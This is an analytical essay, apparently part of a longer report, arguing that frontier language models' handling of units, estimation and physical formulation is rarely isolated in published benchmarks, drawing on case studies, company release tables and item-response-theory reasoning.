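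| Model | Agent | Fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 52.6% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 16.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6% | 3.4% |

The agent did much better even though it had no fixed conversion rules, so conversions don't have to be kept away from the model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conversions, because the agent also read figures more accurately. The lesson about double conversion still applies, since a single agent both read and converted each value. The weak results for Haiku, a smaller model, suggest that this approach depends heavily on the model's ability.

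### Checks from outside the project

Chiang and He gave the models four instructions drawn from published research, such as which form of the transport equation to use. The prompts needed for the whole project fell from 36 to 9 with GPT and from 16 to 10 with Claude. One researcher did the work on one reactor, so practice may account for part of the improvement. The instructions also did little to prevent unit errors, and Claude entered the wrong molar mass while following them. Chiang and He now recommend calculating the inlet velocity by hand at the third stage. This check would have caught the original error, but they added it afterwards and have not tested it on a new project.

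Baker and colleagues began requiring Claude to check the dimensions of every rate coefficient before trusting its value. They report that errors became noticeably rarer and less serious, though they give no counts. The check would have caught the stray division by electron density. Programming languages that track units could check dimensions automatically, but they would miss a wrong value with correct units, such as the inlet velocity of 14.6 m/s.

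The physicists also kept a file of conventions and past decisions, because Claude otherwise returned to wrong assumptions in new sessions. The file needed regular review because it could also carry errors into later sessions. Some early entries recorded tentative conclusions that later proved wrong.

No dimension check could have caught one of the project's errors. The expansion of the universe cools electrons, so the code should have included a cooling term proportional to r, the ratio of the electrons' temperature to the radiation's. Claude instead wrote r − 1, which is also dimensionless but removes the cooling almost entirely. The physicists noticed the error only when they read the equation in the draft of their paper. After Claude corrected it, separate AI reviewers found nothing else wrong with the temperature calculation. A comparison with published tables then showed a discrepancy,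 which Claude dismissed as expected. One of the physicists checked how the temperature changed over time, which led to the discovery of a second error in the same cooling term.

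## Is this ability under-tested?

An ability can be under-tested because few tests of it exist, because AI companies seldom report the results of those tests, or because wrong answers are marked as correct. These problems have different remedies. Building another benchmark doesn't help if nobody runs it on leading models, and running an old one more often doesn't help if its marking program still counts the mistake as correct.

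Many benchmarks test physics problems, including PHYBench, CritPt, CMPhysBench, PhysElite, TPS-CalcBench, MatSciBench and PRL-Bench. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorted 283 benchmarks by subject and purpose, and physics had its own heading. Tests of narrower skills are much scarcer. Only a few experiments restate a question in other units, and none seems to have combined a leading model, a high reasoning setting and tools.

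The argument that companies and researchers neglect this ability has four premises:

1. Much scientific and engineering work depends on handling quantities.
2. The tests that companies report most often rarely isolate this ability.
3. A high overall score does not guarantee it.
4. Tests that isolate it reveal failures that overall scores hide.

If all four premises are true, someone choosing a model to size a pump or plan a radiation dose can't rely on the published scores. Some of the premises are better supported than others.

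### Work that depends on quantities

Few people would dispute the first premise, and AI companies now sell their models for this kind of work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) recommends the models for science, coding and finance. It reports that, before release, the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

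Scientists now analyse data, model molecules, design parts and control instruments through software, as 余 (2026) points out in *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？*. One objection is that software already does most of the calculating, so a scientist mainly needs a model that programs well, and companies test programming thoroughly. But someone still has to choose the numbers, units and equations that go into the program. MooseBench showed how often models get these wrong in files that run without error messages.

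A better objection is that building a working device is already a test. A circuit works only if its voltages, currents and resistances are about right, so a model that designs one must have handled many quantities correctly or found its own mistakes. The three devices are good evidence of what Fable 5.2 can do at its best. They are little help in estimating how often it fails, because Anthropic chose which projects to describe, and any number of other attempts could have failed.

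### What the companies report

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a table comparing the model with its rivals on selected benchmarks. These tables are a reasonable guide to which tests get the most attention. The table in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 flagship model, is especially long, with 40 rows.

| Heading | Rows | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 3 | Agents' Last Exam, OSWorld 2.0, ScreenSpot-Pro |
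| Professional | 7 | AutomationBench, BenchCAD, BrowseComp, OpenScore String Quartets, internal design tasks, internal data science tasks, Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
| Coding | 6 | Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE, FrontierCode (two versions), internal database migration tasks, Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index |
| Academic | 4 | Terminal-Bench Science, FrontierMath Tier 4, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam |
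| Science and health | 4 | GeneBench Pro, MedChemBench, LifeSciBench, HealthBench Professional |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | ExploitBench (two versions), ExploitGym, SRE-Bench, SEC-Bench Pro |
| Alignment | 6 | computer use safety (with and without automatic review), circumvention, ExploitGym honeypot, Impossible ExploitGym, hallucination |
| Long context | 2 | MRCR (two lengths) |
| Abstract reasoning | 3 | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 |

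None of the 40 rows specifically tests estimation, units or physical formulation, although one is devoted to a task as narrow as transcribing string quartet scores.

A broader count would include tests that only partly involve physical quantities. GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and Humanity's Last Exam has a physics part. Terminal-Bench Science covers scientific work on a computer, and BenchCAD tests computer-aided design, which presumably requires parts of the right size. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several tests. That makes about five of the 40 rows, and some of the health and chemistry tests may also contain doses or concentrations.

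GPQA Diamond comes closest to an ordinary physics exam, but it no longer separates strong models. The six models in OpenAI's table scored between 92.6% and 96.0%, a difference of about seven questions out of 198. The benchmark is also multiple choice, a format that inflated scores in the atmospheric science test by Ran and colleagues. A model that fails to convert a power from kilowatts may find no option near its answer and try again.

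OpenAI has since replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists six benchmarks from that release, covering professional work, coding, law and science. In one of them, the Vals Science Index, models interpret biological data and run experiments to find out how a simulated system works. The second task involves a kind of formulation, because the model has to work out the rules behind its measurements.

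The other two companies' tables are shorter. Franzen (2026) reports in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon* that Google's table has 17 rows, and describes the release as aimed mainly at software engineering and cybersecurity. Vonk (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* that Anthropic published a table of 14 benchmarks for that model. The areas 余 mentions are coding, research, cybersecurity, knowledge work, reading charts, designing proteins and searching. These descriptions fit the pattern in OpenAI's table, but they don't rule out a physics test among the remaining rows, so the count of zero applies only to OpenAI's 40 rows.

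Companies also publish long safety reports on new models, called system cards, which concentrate on dangerous abilities. The capability tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems' ability to improve themselves. They don't test whether a model mixes up grams and micrograms, so a company can fulfil its own safety policy without measuring how often its model makes that mistake.

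### Physics results outside the main tables

The best objection to the second premise is that companies and independent testers do report physics results, though less prominently. Google (2026) included the theory papers of the 2025 physics and chemistry Olympiads in its February evaluation of Gemini 3 Deep Think. Artificial Analysis published its own results in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) on the day OpenAI released GPT-6.2. GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Claude Fable 5.2 on the hard part of CritPt v2.

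Some tests of robot control also depend on quantities. On a trial version of Artificial Analysis's benchmark for understanding, planning and acting in the real world, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79, GPT-6.2 Sol 78 and Claude Fable 5.2 75. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results on RoboDojo, in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot using camera images. Fable 5.2 did better than the other leading models in the comparison and than most systems built to control robots, which would be very hard for a model that badly misjudged distances.

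So "rarely reported" is too strong for physics in general but fair for the narrower skills, because a total score on an Olympiad paper or a robot task combines everything the task requires. If a robot drops a bottle, the score doesn't show whether the model misjudged the distance, chose a bad plan or misread the image. CMPhysBench hardly tests the use of units, because most of its answers are formulas and give a model little chance to get a unit wrong.

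### What a benchmark's name promises

A test has good construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure (the "construct"), such as physical reasoning. A driving test has poor construct validity if candidates can pass it by memorising the route. A test can have this fault even if its questions are correct and marked without error.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) proposes a way to check. A language model, GPT-4o in the main study, rates every question in a benchmark on scales for how much it requires various abilities and kinds of knowledge, how unusual it is, how much work it involves and how hard the answer is to guess. The researchers compare these ratings with a tested model's right and wrong answers to see how its success changes as each demand rises. They can then predict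 whether it will answer a new question correctly.

They found that benchmarks often require skills their makers didn't intend to test. In the research on numbers, for example, NumericBench's comparison questions also require counting positions in a long list.

This problem supports the second premise, because a benchmark called "science" or "engineering" may require hardly any unit conversion. It also weakens the fourth, because models can fail a supposedly narrow test of quantities for unrelated reasons. The soil carbon study, for example, also tested whether models noticed that the formula's input units were missing.

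Zhou and colleagues describe a method that could settle some of this with little work. If someone rated the questions in existing physics benchmarks by how much they depend on units or estimation, old results would show how much worse models do on the questions that depend on them heavily. The method would not work for benchmarks with too few such questions.

Ni and colleagues name three other main faults in the benchmarks they surveyed: models may have been trained on the questions, the tests favour some languages and cultures, and the benchmarks don't check whether the reasoning behind an answer is sound or how models cope with changing environments. Marking only the final answer is also a common reason that tests on quantities miss faulty reasoning, because errors can cancel out.

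### How much an overall score can hide

A serious statistical objection to the third premise is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others. Zhou and colleagues cite two analyses of models' benchmark scores. Burnell and colleagues found that three underlying factors explained much of the variation, and Ilić and colleagues found a single general factor. If one general ability explains nearly all the variation, a high overall score would be good evidence that a model handles quantities well, and separate tests would be a waste of money.

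Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) provide the best support for the objection in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They collected 65 models' answers to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks and tested how well a model's answers to a few questions predict its scores on tasks it hasn't attempted. From a model's answers to 16 questions, their method predicted its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. With 128 questions, the error fell below 6 points.

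Their method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for marking human exams. In a simplified form with one general ability and one narrow ability, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = σ(α(g + k × s − d))

Here g is the model's general ability and s is its narrower ability, for example at converting units. The question has difficulty d, and k measures how much answering it depends on the narrower ability. The factor α measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ again maps any value to the range from 0 to 1.

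Suppose two models have the same general ability, g = 2, but one is good with units (s = 1) and the other is poor (s = −2). They take a test of 100 questions, all with α = 1 and d = 0. Five of the questions depend on units (k = 1), and the other 95 don't (k = 0).

| | Good with units | Poor with units |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on an ordinary question | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Chance of success on a question about units | 95.3% | 50.0% |
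| Expected score on the whole test | 88.4% | 86.2% |

A 45-point difference in an important skill changes the total score by about two points. On a 100-question test, chance alone moves a score of 88% by about three points, so nobody could detect the weakness from one run.

A small average error can also hide a few large ones. If the predictions for 107 of the 112 tasks were off by 5 points and those for the other five by 40, the average error would be only 6.6 points. Krumdick and colleagues show that overall ability predicts most scores well, but that doesn't mean it predicts every skill. Their main analysis also leaves out models with extended reasoning, although a preliminary analysis suggests that the results apply to those too.

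For example, in Nusrat's hospital calculations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got nearly all the treatment-beam calculations wrong because it left out a correction. If it answered about 525 questions, as each of the best models did, these errors lowered its overall score by less than four points. But a hospital that used the model for this calculation would get a wrong dose nearly every time.

The third premise is therefore true, and probably the best supported after the first, but the objection limits its importance. A strong model is likely to be better with quantities than a weak one, so overall scores are reasonable for choosing a shortlist, though they are a poor way to decide whether a model can do a particular calculation unsupervised.

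### Failures at low settings and high scores at high ones

The fourth premise requires models that score high overall but fail a narrow test. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to be a good example. It scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond in OpenAI's table, but its accuracy in the soil carbon study fell by 28 points when the researchers restated the units.

However, OpenAI's table gives each model's best score at any reasoning setting, while the soil study ran GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning switched off and without tools. Comparing the two results therefore can't separate the effect of the units from the effect of the setting. MooseBench and the experiments on averaging Fermi estimates have the same weakness. Extended reasoning greatly improved GPT-5's multiplication, so these tests may exaggerate the failures of models run at their best settings.

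How much this matters depends on how people use the models. Running a model at full strength is slow and expensive, and the companies don't recommend it for everyday work. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic advises developers to use Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks. For replies that a person is waiting for, it suggests starting with the smaller Sonnet 5.5 at low or medium effort, but warns that faster settings can miss more. An engineer who asks a quick question about a pipe may well get an answer from a model at one of these settings. The release table shows the best the model can do, and the narrow tests often show something closer to the worst. Most people's use falls somewhere between the two, and few published results on units cover that range.

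Some failures occurred with tools available, as in PRBench and in Claude's work on the cosmology code. These cases are better evidence for the fourth premise because they resemble real work. But they involved models from the first half of 2026, and neither project counted unit errors separately.

Some narrow tests also found no clear weakness. Even a very small Qwen model solved nearly all of Atta-Duncan's restated word problems when it could write out its working. Physicists at Yale found that most of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent failures on textbook and Olympiad problems came from bad questions or bad marking. The evidence strongly supports the fourth premise for quick answers, hidden units and long projects, but it now contradicts the premise for clearly worded problems that a leading model can think about at length.

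### Would a calculator or a unit library be enough?

A calculator alone can't remove these failures, since letting models run code hardly changed their scores in materials science and atmospheric science. If a simple tool could remove them, the lack of tests would matter much less.

A unit library, which keeps track of each number's unit, is more promising. It would have prevented the skipped conversions in the soil carbon study if the model had labelled both the input and the formula correctly. It would also have caught the mix-up between centimetres and metres in Mistral Small 4's answer. It could not have caught an inlet velocity calculated at the wrong temperature, a missing boundary condition in a simulation or a bad assumption in a Fermi problem.

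The objection is therefore partly right, but it supports different tests rather than fewer. Companies sell models together with tools, so testers should measure how often the combination goes wrong and how often the model uses a unit library when it should. Asking the same questions with no tool, with a calculator and with a unit library would show which errors each tool fixes. This would be simple to do because it needs no new questions.

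### Who gains from declaring a gap

Researchers have a reason to overstate models' failures. Krumdick and colleagues note that thousands of benchmarks for language models already exist, and a new one attracts more attention if leading models do badly on it. Benchmark builders also have less reason to investigate low scores than high ones. Faulty questions usually lower a model's score, so mistakes that nobody looks for tend to exaggerate the model's failures.

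The Yale audit shows how large this effect can be: it attributed only 12 of 250 rejected answers to model error. Commercial interests can add to the bias. Most of ORCA's creators, for example, work for a company that sells an alternative to chatbot arithmetic. This doesn't prove that anyone exaggerated on purpose, but it is a good reason to distrust a very low score until someone outside the project has checked the answers marked wrong.

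Some researchers look for their own mistakes. Atta-Duncan corrected the scores from a marking program that couldn't read scientific notation, and Song and colleagues corrected wrong signs in their own reference files. Results from people who publish such corrections deserve more trust, even when they report a large gap.

AI companies have the opposite incentive, because they choose which tests to put in their tables. According to Franzen, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score in 15 of the 17 rows that Google published. OpenAI did include a test on which its model trailed, Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% and the three Claude models in the table scored between 63.6% and 65.0%. But a company gains little by publishing a test of unit conversion, because readers would expect a score of about 99%, and 70% would be embarrassing.

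### Why good tests are scarce

Cost explains part of the shortage, though more for some abilities than for others. Unit conversion tests cost little to produce, because a program can write a thousand word problems, restate each in other units and calculate both answers. Changing the units also turns an old question into one that models can't have memorised in that form. Results for leading models at high settings are therefore probably missing because researchers have prioritised other work.

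Tests of formulation take far more work to make because experts have to write and check them. Reviewing CritPt's 71 challenges took more than 40 hours each. That adds up to over 2,840 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work for one person, not counting the time spent writing them. Even so, Yale's physicists found faults in more than a third of the challenges they examined.

Reference solutions are particularly difficult to write and check. In a simulation, an expert has to write the reference file, which can contain the same kinds of errors as a model's file, as MooseBench's wrong signs showed. Checking a reference properly means solving the problem again by another method, which roughly doubles the work. Hard problems make this worse because fewer people can check the reference.

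Estimates have no single right answer. Two sensible people can disagree by a factor of three about how much water a school uses, and a strict marker would fail one of them. Testers can remove the ambiguity by specifying the number of students and the litres per student, but the question then tests only multiplication. They can also accept any answer within a factor of ten, but this lets poor estimates pass. Renda and colleagues avoided these problems by asking for statistics they could calculate from large datasets. This works well where such data exist, but it excludes most questions for which people need an estimate.

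Answers with units are hard to mark automatically, even when the correct answer is known. To mark "4.19 min" against a reference of 251.2 seconds, a program has to separate the number from the unit, recognise "min" as minutes, check that both units measure time, multiply by 60, and accept 251.4 as close enough to 251.2. It can fail at any of these steps. The letter m can stand for metres, the prefix milli- or a mass, and converting a temperature from Celsius involves addition, while most unit conversions only involve multiplication. Many testers avoid the problem by telling the model which unit to use. This makes marking more reliable, but the test no longer measures whether the model would have chosen a suitable unit or stated one at all.

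Running the tests is another expense, especially for models that reason at length. Ni and colleagues list the cost of computing and staff among the main obstacles to large-scale testing. Krumdick and colleagues found that an average question about faulty tables cost 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as one about world religions. When their method took these differences in cost into account, it needed about 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000 to reach the same accuracy.

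Savings like this could worsen the neglect of narrow skills. The method selects questions whose answers best predict performance on a wide range of other tasks and drops those that add little. A question about restated units may be very useful for predicting skill at unit conversion but hardly useful for predicting performance in law, coding or history, so the method would rarely select it. Testers could prevent this by including unit conversion among the skills they want to predict, but they would first need a set of reliable questions about it.
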